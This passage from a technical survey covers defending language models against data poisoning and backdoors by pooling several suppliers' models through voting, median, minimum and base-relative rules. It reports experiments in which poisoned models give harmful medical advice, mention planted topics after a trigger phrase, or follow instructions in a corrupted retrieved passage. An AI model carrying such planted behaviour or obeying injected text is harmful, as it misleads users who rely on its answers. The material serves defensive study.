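In a separate experiment, Narang and colleagues made the bad suppliers a large majority. They added joke examples to the bad medical data and divided it among five suppliers, with 1,762 examples each. A sixth supplier had the same amount of benign advice and jokes. The wanted behavior, joking, still had slightly more support than the harmful behavior, with six suppliers teaching it rather than five. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 16 medical prompts.

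| Method | Bad medical answers | Answers with the joke | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 0 | 320 |
| Pooled training data | 28 | 280 | 320 |
| Averaged weights | 43 | 268 | 320 |
| Minimum pool | 22 | 257 | 320 |
| Base-relative minimum | 5 | 251 | 320 |
| Consensus sampling, s = 1 | 2 | 81 | 89 |

The base-relative minimum came within two bad answers of the base model even though five of the six suppliers were bad, and it kept almost as many jokes as the ordinary minimum. The ordinary minimum was hardly better than training on everything, with 22 bad answers against 28. The planted behavior seems to have been fairly weak here, since pooled training produced bad advice only 9 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent in the four-model experiment with three bad models.

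Consensus sampling gave the fewest bad answers in the table, but only because it abstained on 231 requests. Of the answers it gave, 2.2 percent were bad, compared with 1.6 percent for the base-relative minimum.

### Does the student keep what the pool achieved?

In most of the experiments, training a student on the pooled answers changed very little. The table shows the counts for the pool, then for its student.

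| Experiment | Rule | Wanted behavior | Unwanted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted openings | minimum | 305 → 301 of 320 | 0 → 0 of 320 |
| One supplier without the joke | quorum of three | 104 → 115 of 128 | 0 → 0 of 128 |
| One bad medical model of four | base-relative minimum | 312 → 311 of 360 | 3 → 4 of 80 |
| Two bad of four | base-relative minimum | 312 → 315 of 360 | 4 → 3 of 80 |
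| Three bad of four | base-relative minimum | 313 → 312 of 360 | 3 → 2 of 80 |
| Five bad of six | base-relative minimum | 251 → 203 of 320 | 5 → 12 of 320 |

In the four-model experiment, Narang and colleagues trained each student on 4,096 pooled answers. They didn't filter the answers for good or bad behavior, so the training data included the pool's occasional bad advice.

The last row is the exception. The student gave 12 bad medical answers, compared with the pool's 5, and lost about a fifth of the jokes. Only 277 of its 320 medical answers met the judge's coherence threshold, so the student may simply have become a worse model. Its count of broadly misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2 to 1, so a developer who looked only at that count would have missed the decline. Narang and colleagues warn that they didn't run the pool and the student under fully matched conditions,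 and that the model and judge versions may have differed. The increase in bad medical answers could also be due to chance.

Even so, the guarantees for a pool don't automatically extend to a student. The bound on the base-relative minimum comes from a calculation at every token, which the student doesn't do. A developer therefore has to test the student directly, and such tests tend to miss backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only after a secret trigger. None of these experiments used a backdoor.

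### Models behind an outside service

Narang and colleagues also tried the rules on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an older OpenAI model, and Kimi K2.6, a much newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used both through an API, a service that runs the model and returns its output, and couldn't fine-tune them this way. Instead, they imitated two suppliers by giving the same model two different hidden instructions. Both instructions asked for a joke at the end, but one added a slight preference for pandas and the other for eagles. This tests the pooling rule alone, without poisoned training.

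The services returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and up to twenty from Kimi. The minimum rule can score a token only if it appears on both instructed models' lists. The base-relative minimum, which is a median of three here, can score a token only if it appears on at least two of the three lists, counting the base model's.

| | GPT-3.5: extra animal answers | GPT-3.5: abstains | Kimi: extra animal answers | Kimi: abstains |
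|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda instruction | 74.5 points | 0 of 200 | 41.0 points | 0 of 200 |
| Eagle instruction | 64.0 points | 0 of 200 | 33.5 points | 0 of 200 |
| Minimum pool | 1.4 points | 61 of 200 | 5.1 points | 44 of 200 |
| Base-relative minimum | 2.3 points | 20 of 200 | 1.5 points | 1 of 200 |

The first and third columns give the increase over the base model among completed answers. Both rules removed nearly all of it, and both kept the joke in at least 95 percent of the completed answers to ordinary requests. The two rules differ too little in those columns to be ranked. They differ clearly in abstention, because the minimum has a shorter list of tokens to choose from.

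The preferences were mild by design. With stronger wording, each instructed model became almost certain of its own animal, the lists had nothing in common, and the minimum rule abstained on about three quarters of the animal questions. Narang and colleagues weakened the wording twice until abstention fell to a tenth. They tuned it on GPT-3.5 using one of the rules they were testing, so GPT-3.5's abstention rates partly reflect that tuning. They then used the same wording for Kimi. Another limitation is that the base model almost never named either animal, so a rule could match it just by never saying "panda" or "eagle".

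### The comparison that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared the linear, logarithmic, minimum and median pools on poisoned language models. Narang and colleagues analyzed the linear and logarithmic pools only theoretically, so averaged weights and pooled training data are only stand-ins for them.

Averaging weights is probably closer to the logarithmic pool. A language model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. If the logits changed in proportion to the weights, averaging the weight changes would average the logits, which gives exactly the logarithmic pool. In real networks they don't, so the match is rough. Still, the steady climb from 5 to 19 to 29 bad answers resembles the logarithmic pool's climb in the earlier five-model example.

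The linear pool needs no stand-in, because its expected results can be calculated. Over whole answers, it picks one of the four models at random, so its expected number of bad answers is the average of the four models' counts. With one bad model, that is (39 + 3 + 5 + 2) / 4, or about 12 of 80. With two it is about 23, and with three it is 33. The linear pool would have done worse than the minimum in all three combinations, and far worse than the base-relative minimum. Its figures are close to those for pooled training data, which were 17, 19 and 34. A linear pool that works token by token could give different numbers, because the benign models would help finish each answer.

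The same method gives an estimate for the median, again assuming that the models in each group are identical. With one bad model out of four, the two middle probabilities both come from benign models, so the median should match the quorum rule's 1 bad answer. With three bad models, both come from bad models, and the median should match the quorum rule's 36. With two bad models, the median averages a benign and a bad probability, which makes it a token-by-token linear pool, so it should give more bad answers than the quorum rule's 13.

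One study, *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested the logarithmic pool directly against planted answers. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300 prompts paired with irrelevant, mildly insulting answers. They pooled it with a clean 7-billion-parameter version, varied the weights, and scored how closely the output matched the planted insults.

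| Weight of the poisoned model | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with planted answers | 62.9 | 59.1 | 43.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Score on a logic test | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The insults hardly decline until the poisoned model's weight falls below about 0.6, then drop sharply. These figures are for a temperature of 0.2, at which the software nearly always picks the top token, so a planted answer disappears suddenly once the clean model's probabilities outweigh the poisoned model's. Equal weights would fall in the range where the insults drop fastest. The logic score declines gradually, so a weight of 0.4 removes most of the insults with a moderate drop in that score.

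Li and colleagues also let the poisoned model write the first two tokens alone and the clean model write the rest. Planted answers became rare, although safety-trained models had often continued a harmful opening in earlier experiments. The clean model may have rarely completed the planted insults because an insult unrelated to the question is hard to guess from its first two tokens. In both tests, the developer knew which model was clean and could give it more weight.

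In the copyright experiments by Abad and colleagues, neither model was clean. The equal-weight logarithmic pool copied long passages, but its code passed 45 percent of the tests in one standard set, slightly more than the code from either model alone. A developer who checked only code quality would not have noticed the copying.

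## How well do voting and averaging do in other poisoning defenses?

A developer who doesn't know which supplier each example came from can still divide the data at random, train a model on each part, and pool the models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) do this with language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split the training data into separate parts, called shards, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each. The copies then vote on every token, and all of them continue from the token with the most votes.

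### How many poisoned examples does it take?

This design lets the developer calculate a certificate, which here is a guarantee that an answer would stay the same even if an attacker had added a certain number of training examples. Each example is in only one shard, so it can change only one vote. In the worst case, one poisoned example makes its model switch from the winning token to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, then $k$ added examples can't change the result as long as

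$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

Adding or removing an example counts as one change. Rewriting an example counts as two, because the new version may land in a different shard.

Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for token A, 6 for B and 2 for C. A leads B by 6 votes, so the certificate covers two poisoned examples, and a third could produce a tie. Electing X, which has no votes, is harder because the attacker would have to move six votes from A to X just to reach a three-way tie between A, B and X. Ghitu and Wicker call the guarantee that the output doesn't change "stability" and the guarantee against a particular harmful output "validity". The certificate for several tokens in a row is the smallest of their individual certificates.

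In their largest test, 500 copies of a small model each learned from 100 examples of how to call software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the models call a different tool, which is about the highest number that can be certified with 500 votes. The models chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, up from 40 percent before training. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

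The certificates for ordinary conversation were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 shards of preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. With OLMo-1B, the first token was safe from one poisoned example on 95 percent of prompts and from nine poisoned examples on 46 percent. The part of the answer that couldn't change averaged six tokens against one poisoned example and half a token against nine.

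*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced this kind of certificate for image classifiers. It assigns each image to a shard using only the image itself, so adding one image never moves another to a different shard. For at least half the test images, the certificate covered more than 500 added images on a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on a set of small color photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the certificate by using each example to train several models. There may be little left to gain. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting over shards is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense for large data sets.

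The certificates also apply to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger doesn't matter as long as the attacker has to poison the training data to succeed.

### Voting as a pooling rule

Voting puts all of each model's probability on its most likely token, averages the resulting distributions (linear pooling), and picks the top token. It is therefore the limit of linear pooling as the temperature approaches zero both before and after pooling.

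Votes aren't weighted by confidence, so a poisoned model has no more influence when it gives good tokens extremely low probabilities. In the main five-model example, A wins four votes to one whether the poisoned model gives it a probability of 0.05 or 10⁻¹². With two poisoned models, A still wins three to two, although X had the higher probability in the linear pool.

But a vote also ignores the probabilities that clean models give to the tokens they didn't choose. Suppose three clean models each give X 0.01 and give the ordinary wordings A, B and C 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, each in a different order, so that each model has a different top choice. Two poisoned models give X 0.5 and split the rest equally among A, B and C. X wins with two votes, since A, B and C get one each. The median pool gives X 1 percent, because three of the five models give it 0.01. Even the linear pool puts X at 21 percent,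 behind A, B and C at 26 percent each.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) addresses this problem with a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading tokens it scores higher. In the example, X meets one of the ordinary wordings in the second round and loses by three votes to two. With the same 20 OLMo-1B models, Ghitu and Wicker found that 62 percent of first tokens were safe from nine poisoned examples with a run-off, compared with 46 percent without one. With Gemma2-2B, the share rose from 10 to 42 percent.

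A run-off can still fail if the clean votes are scattered too widely. Suppose five clean models vote for five different wordings, while two poisoned models vote for X and two other poisoned models vote for Y. The second round is then between X and Y, even though most of the models are clean.

Voting on phrases instead of tokens tends to scatter the votes further, since two models agree only if they choose all the same words. It is faster, though, because each model can write several tokens before the models have to wait for one another. Ghitu and Wicker tried phrases of five tokens and got certificates similar to those for single tokens. Later phrases had stronger certificates than earlier ones because the models often ended up giving the same stock refusal.

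### An attack far beyond the certificate

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the 20-shard ensembles directly. They altered about 10 percent of the preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen topic. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" The table shows how much more often the models mentioned the topic than a clean model did, first for one model trained on all the data and then for the vote. The temperature was 0.25.

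| Planted topic | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% → 0.0% | 1.3% → 0.3% | 33.6% → 3.7% |
| Trump | 35.7% → 1.5% | 3.6% → 1.0% | 26.8% → 1.4% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% → 1.6% | 4.5% → 0.4% | 8.9% → 0.3% |
| Tesla | 34.2% → 2.8% | 10.9% → 0.5% | 24.1% → 1.6% |

The vote reduced the attack in every case, and again at a temperature of 0.8. The certificate can't explain this, because with 20 shards it covers at most nine poisoned examples. If the altered examples were spread evenly, every shard was about 10 percent poisoned, so there was no majority of clean shards to outvote the others.

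One likely reason is that each model in the ensemble learned the backdoor less well. Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard's model for only 250, to keep the total amount of training equal. Each shard's model also saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which could matter a lot if, as Souly and colleagues found, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The vote may also have helped, because if every model would mention Trump in a third of its answers, the most popular token will usually be something else. Testing one shard's model alone would show how much of the improvement came from the shorter training.

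### What if a whole supplier is bad?

A certificate that counts examples gives little protection against a hostile supplier, because random sharding spreads that supplier's examples over all the models. If the supplier provided 1,000 examples, each of 20 shards would receive about 50 of them. Even the certificate of 249 from the tool-calling test covers only a supplier that provides less than 0.5 percent of the data.

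If the developer knows which supplier each example came from, it can make each supplier's data one shard. The same formula then gives the number of bad suppliers the certificate covers, no matter how many examples each one corrupts. For example, if eight suppliers' models vote six to two, the gap is four and the certificate covers one bad supplier, while a unanimous vote would raise that to only three.

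The clean models are also likely to disagree more. Random shards of one data set resemble each other, but two honest suppliers may teach their models different wording or skills, which splits the clean vote. In Narang and colleagues' medical experiment, the clean models were nearly identical, so a vote should have done about as well as the quorum of three when one model was bad, and about as badly when three were bad. With two good and two bad models, the vote would often have been tied.

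### Adding up probabilities over documents

The same approach can protect a single model from bad documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents related to a question and gives the model both. An attacker can plant a web page that says the highest mountain is Mount Fuji, without touching the training data.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defense called RobustRAG. One version works token by token:

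1. The model reads each retrieved passage separately, and the software drops passages that the model finds irrelevant.
2. For each possible next token, the software adds up the probabilities from the remaining passages.
3. If the top token leads the second by more than a threshold $\eta$, the software uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any documents.

This is a linear pool without the division by the number of passages, and it then picks the top token. Unlike a vote, it keeps the model's confidence, but one bad passage can still add at most 1 to any token's total. Therefore, $k$ bad passages can reduce the lead of the clean passages' favorite by at most $k$. If that lead is greater than $\eta + k$, the result is certain.

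With one bad passage and a threshold of 1, the fallback stops the attacker from making the software choose a new token, because no token can overtake the clean favorite by more than 1. At worst, the attacker can force the software to use the token chosen without documents. The fallback resembles the base-relative minimum, which returns to the base model when the sources disagree.

Xiang and colleagues certify a whole answer by following every path the attacker could force and scoring the worst resulting answer. The certificate covers any text in the bad passage, wherever the passage appears in the search results, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. It applies to one question and its retrieved passages, so the developer has to repeat the calculation for each question and needs the correct answer to score the results.

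The main tests used ten passages, one of them bad. Without an attack, Llama-2-7B answered 61 percent of questions about recent news correctly, both with ordinary retrieval and with summed probabilities. When the bad passage contained instructions to give a false answer, accuracy with ordinary retrieval fell to 1 percent, and the model gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time. With summed probabilities, accuracy was 59 percent, and the model gave the attacker's answer 5 percent of the time. The defense could guarantee correct answers against all attacks for only 31 percent of the questions, well below the 59 percent it answered correctly under this attack.

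Falling back too often removes most of the benefit of retrieval. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, its average quality score was 78 with ordinary retrieval and 59 without documents. The score was 71 with a threshold of 1 and 63 with a threshold of 4.

Another version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear in enough of them, and asks the model to answer again using only those keywords. This quorum vote on keywords can count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as agreeing. In the keyword tests, the certificates fell to zero when five of the ten passages were bad.

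None of this protects against a poisoned model, because the same model reads all the passages and a behavior planted during its training can appear in every prediction. RobustRAG also has to run the model separately on each passage. *PRA-RAG* (2026) avoids this by averaging the passages before the model reads them. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, selects a subset of these lists, and takes their weighted average.

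### Mixing in a small clean model

A developer that trusts one model can use the logarithmic pool without needing a majority of clean models. Li and colleagues took a weighted average of the logits of a large suspect model and a small clean one.

In their experiment with planted insults, a weight of 0.4 on the poisoned model removed most of the insults. At that weight, the pool also predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than either model, with 76.8 percent correct, compared with 76.3 for the poisoned model and 74.9 for the clean one. Li and colleagues got similar results when they trained a 13-billion-parameter code model on 300 unusual pieces of code and pooled it with a 7-billion-parameter version that hadn't seen them. At a weight of 0.6, exact copying of eight or more tokens in a row fell by 87 percent, and at 0.4 it disappeared. The share of programming problems solved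 within ten attempts fell only from 49.3 to 47.8 percent.

The developer has to know which model is clean, because a vote between only two models can't identify it. If the developer had mixed up the two models in the insult experiment and given the poisoned one a weight of 0.6, the score for matching the planted answers would have been more than four times as high.

A clean model may also be hard to find. Li and colleagues suggest training a small one on carefully checked data, but considered this too expensive for their study, so they used public models. These were clean only in that nobody had trained them on the planted examples. They acknowledge that public models may have problems of their own, since developers train small and large models on similar web data.

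### Robust averages in federated distillation

In federated distillation, participants train their own models and send a server their predictions on shared, unlabeled examples. The server pools the predictions and trains a model on the result, much as Narang and colleagues train a student. Researchers have compared several pooling rules under attack in this setting, though mostly on image classification and by overall accuracy.

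*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the plain average with one that discards outliers. The attacks known at the time lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Roux and colleagues later tested stronger attacks, in which 9 of 20 participants put all their probability on either the class to which the honest models gave the lowest probability or the class least similar to the one they gave the highest. The table gives the final accuracy on one set of images, which was 80.2 percent when all participants were honest.

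| Rule | Least likely class | Least similar class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool) | 54.6% | 45.9% |
| Geometric median | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| Cronus | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| ExpGuard | 77.4% | 79.2% |

The geometric median is the distribution with the smallest total distance to all the predictions. Roux and colleagues used it instead of taking the median of each class separately, which would have needed rescaling. Cronus removes the outliers and averages the remaining half of the predictions. ExpGuard, which Roux and colleagues developed, is a linear pool that lowers a participant's weight each time that participant's predictions are unusual.

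Roux and colleagues then found a way around their own defense by having the hostile participants copy, for each example, whichever honest prediction would do the most damage. ExpGuard's accuracy fell to about 73 percent under both attacks, slightly below that of the plain mean. This is a serious problem for accuracy but less so for planted behaviors, because a model that only copies clean predictions can't give X more probability than some clean model does.

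A defense can remove suspect models entirely instead of reducing their influence. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that groups similar models, discards the groups that look malicious, and trains on the predictions of the rest. The discarded models get zero weight, so this works only if the developer can tell poisoned models from merely unusual ones.

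*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) pooled predictions from 17 models, 4 of them hostile, at the time of answering. The rules tested included the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest few probabilities for each class and averages the rest. The table shows accuracy on images from 100 classes under three attacks. The hostile models reversed their own scores, promoted the second most likely class, or searched for the predictions that would do the most damage under the rule in use.

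| Rule | Reversed scores | Second most likely class | Search for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool) | 78.8% | 56.0% | 39.2% |
| Median | 65.8% | 62.9% | 41.7% |
| Geometric median | 75.4% | 59.6% | 39.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 74.8% | 60.8% | 44.9% |
| Trained network | 78.0% | 63.7% | 49.6% |

The median was 13 points worse than the mean against reversed scores but 7 points better when the attackers promoted the second most likely class. Dhasade and colleagues trained the network in the last row on labeled examples with simulated attacks and combined it with a trimmed mean, so it isn't a fixed pooling rule. A developer could do the same for language models, but would need examples labeled with the right output and a good idea of what attackers might do.

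Their theorem about the trimmed mean requires a larger lead when honest models disagree more. The rule is sure to choose the same class as the average of all the models' uncorrupted predictions if that class leads by a large enough margin. With 4 hostile models out of 17, this guarantee requires a margin of at least 5.6 times the standard deviation of the uncorrupted probabilities, measured on the class where they vary most. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the leading class needs a lead of 56 percentage points. At 0.2, the required lead is more than 100 points, so the guarantee can't apply.

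The median's poor result against reversed scores probably has the same cause. The participants had different mixtures of images, so only a few of them may have recognized a given class well, and a confident minority has little effect on the median. When Dhasade and colleagues divided the images more unevenly, the median fell to 55.1 percent against reversed scores, while the mean reached 75.6 percent. Taking the median across language models could lose skills in the same way if each supplier specializes in something different.

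## When does agreement between models fail as a test of safety?

A pooling rule measures how many models support an answer and how strongly. This helps against planted behavior only if the wanted behavior has more support than the unwanted one, a condition that Narang and colleagues call the support margin. If $S_b$ is the set of suppliers that teach the wanted behavior and $S_c$ is the set that teach an unwanted behavior $c$, the assumption is that

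$$|S_b| > |S_c| \quad \text{for every unwanted behavior } c.$$

The assumption guarantees that a suitable quorum exists, but not that the developer will choose it. In the medical experiment with three bad models, four suppliers taught the commands and three taught the harmful advice, which satisfied the assumption. A quorum of three still gave bad advice in 36 of 80 answers, because the three bad models were enough to meet it. The quorum had to be four.

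Hostile suppliers can also shrink the margin by leaving out the skill. With eight suppliers, the margin holds when up to seven share an unwanted behavior if those hostile suppliers also teach the skill, but when at most three do if they leave it out.

Narang and colleagues built the margin into their experiments. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that independently collected data sets would have it.

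### One actor under several names

A single actor can fake support by selling data under several names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose four clean models give A, B and X the usual probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and one actor's data produces the moderately poisoned model, which gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The table shows the pooled probability of X when the actor sells the same data under one name and under five.

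| Pool | One name | Five names |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18.8% | 50.4% |
| Logarithmic | 3.8% | 30.7% |
| Minimum | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Median | 1% | 90% |

Extra copies of a poisoned model don't affect the minimum pool or the base-relative minimum. In the linear and logarithmic pools, a developer could weight suppliers by the amount of data they provide, so that an actor gains nothing by splitting one data set among five names. But the actor could still gain weight by selling more data.

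Two models from different companies are not necessarily independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed. They knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

### Shared pages and a shared starting model

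Honest suppliers can end up with the same poisoned training data if they copy the same web pages. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 were at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern.

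This makes copying much worse for a pool than random sharding. If a developer divides a data set with 250 poisoned documents among 20 shards, each shard gets about 12, which may be too few to install the backdoor. If 20 suppliers all copy the same 250 documents, every model gets the full dose and a vote among them offers no protection. (The threshold of 250 comes from training from scratch, so it may be quite different for fine-tuning.)

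Suppliers can also share a problem that nobody planted. Narang and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned a model on bird names and found that it acted as if it were the nineteenth century in unrelated contexts. The researchers did not notice at first that the names were archaic. If several suppliers used the same outdated field guide, they could all teach this behavior.

Fine-tuned copies may also inherit a backdoor from their base model. If fine-tuning leaves it untouched in every copy, all the pools will reproduce it. Further training on clean data may weaken it. Souly and colleagues found this with a backdoor that switched the model's language, but how quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training.

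The base-relative minimum is the worst choice if only some suppliers' data removes the backdoor. Suppose that after a trigger, the base model produces the backdoored output X with a probability of 30 percent and the output A with a probability of 70 percent. Training on data from three of the suppliers lowers X to 1 percent, while training on the fourth supplier's data changes nothing. X then has a probability of 1 percent in the median pool, 1.4 percent in the minimum pool, 2.5 percent in the logarithmic pool and 8.3 percent in the linear pool. The base-relative minimum returns it to 30 percent.

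### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

A developer could avoid a shared base model by pooling models from different companies, but these models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for some models coming from the same company.

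Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 often made the same errors. Each model chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

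If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For these three, that is 1.4. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so adding similar models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine models were worth about two independent ones, and that adding more could never bring the number above about 2.6. These figures describe the amount of independent evidence and don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

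Shared knowledge doesn't fully explain the correlation between models' answers. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed much more often than chance would predict.

Choosing models from different families may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the joint rate is

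$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the joint error rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

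The formula shows that accuracy can matter more than diversity. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate to 10 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 cuts joint errors to 4.2 percent.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. They would never all be wrong together if the third model erred exactly when one, but not both, of the others did.

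In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among them could get those problems right. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.3 percent of the problems.

Agreement can still be useful for choosing answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from 12 candidate answers written by one model. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the chosen answer was right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for that model's own most common answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers than other ensembles of similar ability on all ten benchmarks,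 though the largest reduction was 4.3 per hundred questions.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they are weak evidence about deliberate backdoors. Two models may fail on the same math problems without sharing a secret trigger. Correlated errors are a bigger concern for flaws that nobody planted, such as common but dangerous medical advice. Similarity also helps pooling, because the outputs of similar clean models overlap more, so a system that requires agreement abstains less often.

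Jailbreaks can make models agree on a harmful answer even if every supplier is honest. Suppose each of five models is vulnerable to 5 percent of jailbreaks. If their failures were independent, only 0.12 percent of jailbreaks would work on three or more models. If the same 5 percent worked on all five, a majority would fail on all of that 5 percent, about 40 times as many. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks do work on many models, so the second calculation may be more accurate for those.

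### When the minority is right

A pool can also suppress a correct answer that only one model knows. Suppose the fifth model in the main example isn't poisoned but has learned about a rare drug interaction, and X is the correct warning. It gives X a probability of 0.90, while the other four give it 0.01. These inputs are the same as before, so the median pool still gives X 0.01, as it would for a planted advertisement.

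Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because the best model could also be the malicious one. Any rule that uses only the models' probabilities for the current question has the same drawback, because it can't suppress a behavior in one situation and keep it in another if both situations produce the same probabilities.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

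### Can reliability weights recover the lost answers?

A developer could give more weight to models that have done well on other questions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for multiple-choice questions with $K$ options. If model $i$ is right with probability $x_i$, and the models' errors are independent, its vote should have the weight

$$\omega_i = \log \frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

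With two options, a model that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.41. The better model therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones. This is a form of multiplicative pooling, because each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer.

The developer often doesn't know the accuracies, so Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the models agree. With two options, models $i$ and $j$, with accuracies $x_i$ and $x_j$, agree with probability $x_i x_j + (1-x_i)(1-x_j)$. Three models form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. A second solution, in which every model is usually wrong, fits equally well, so the method has to assume that the models do better than chance.

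In tests of four models on general-knowledge questions, these weights raised accuracy from 89.3 percent under majority voting to 90.4 percent. On the hard questions, where at least two models chose the same wrong answer, accuracy rose from 17.2 to 24.8 percent. The weights therefore recovered some minority answers but still produced wrong answers to about three quarters of the hard questions.

The main experiments had no malicious models, and a supplier could easily mislead the estimate by submitting the same model under two names. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time, and two identical copies of another are right 70 percent of the time. The better model agrees with each copy on 66 percent of questions, while the copies always agree with each other. Solving the three equations for pairwise agreement gives an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for the copies and 66 percent for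 the better model.

Another approach looks for an informed minority by also asking voters to predict how others will vote. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so "Philadelphia" gets fewer votes than people predict on average. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which here is Harrisburg.

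This doesn't seem to work reliably for language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried it with five models on four sets of questions and found no consistent improvement, because the models rarely included a minority that knew the answer and expected the others to be wrong. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested this rule and several related ones on 871 code-review questions, and all were slightly less accurate than a plain majority vote.

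A developer could also use a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. Hossain and colleagues recommend this because no fixed rule they tested worked best both when most models shared an error and when only a smaller group did. On eight other data sets, their selection method chose the plain majority vote every time. Trusted examples may not help against a backdoor, because they are unlikely to contain its secret trigger.

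Reliability weights use information from other questions, so Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't rule them out. But like Neyman and Roughgarden's learned weights, they can be high for a backdoored model that answers well until its trigger appears.

### Small risks over many requests

The risk bounds apply to one prompt at a time. If each request has an independent risk $r$ of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $m$ requests is $1 - (1-r)^m$. When $r$ is ten in a million, that chance is 1 percent after 1,000 requests and 63 percent after 100,000.

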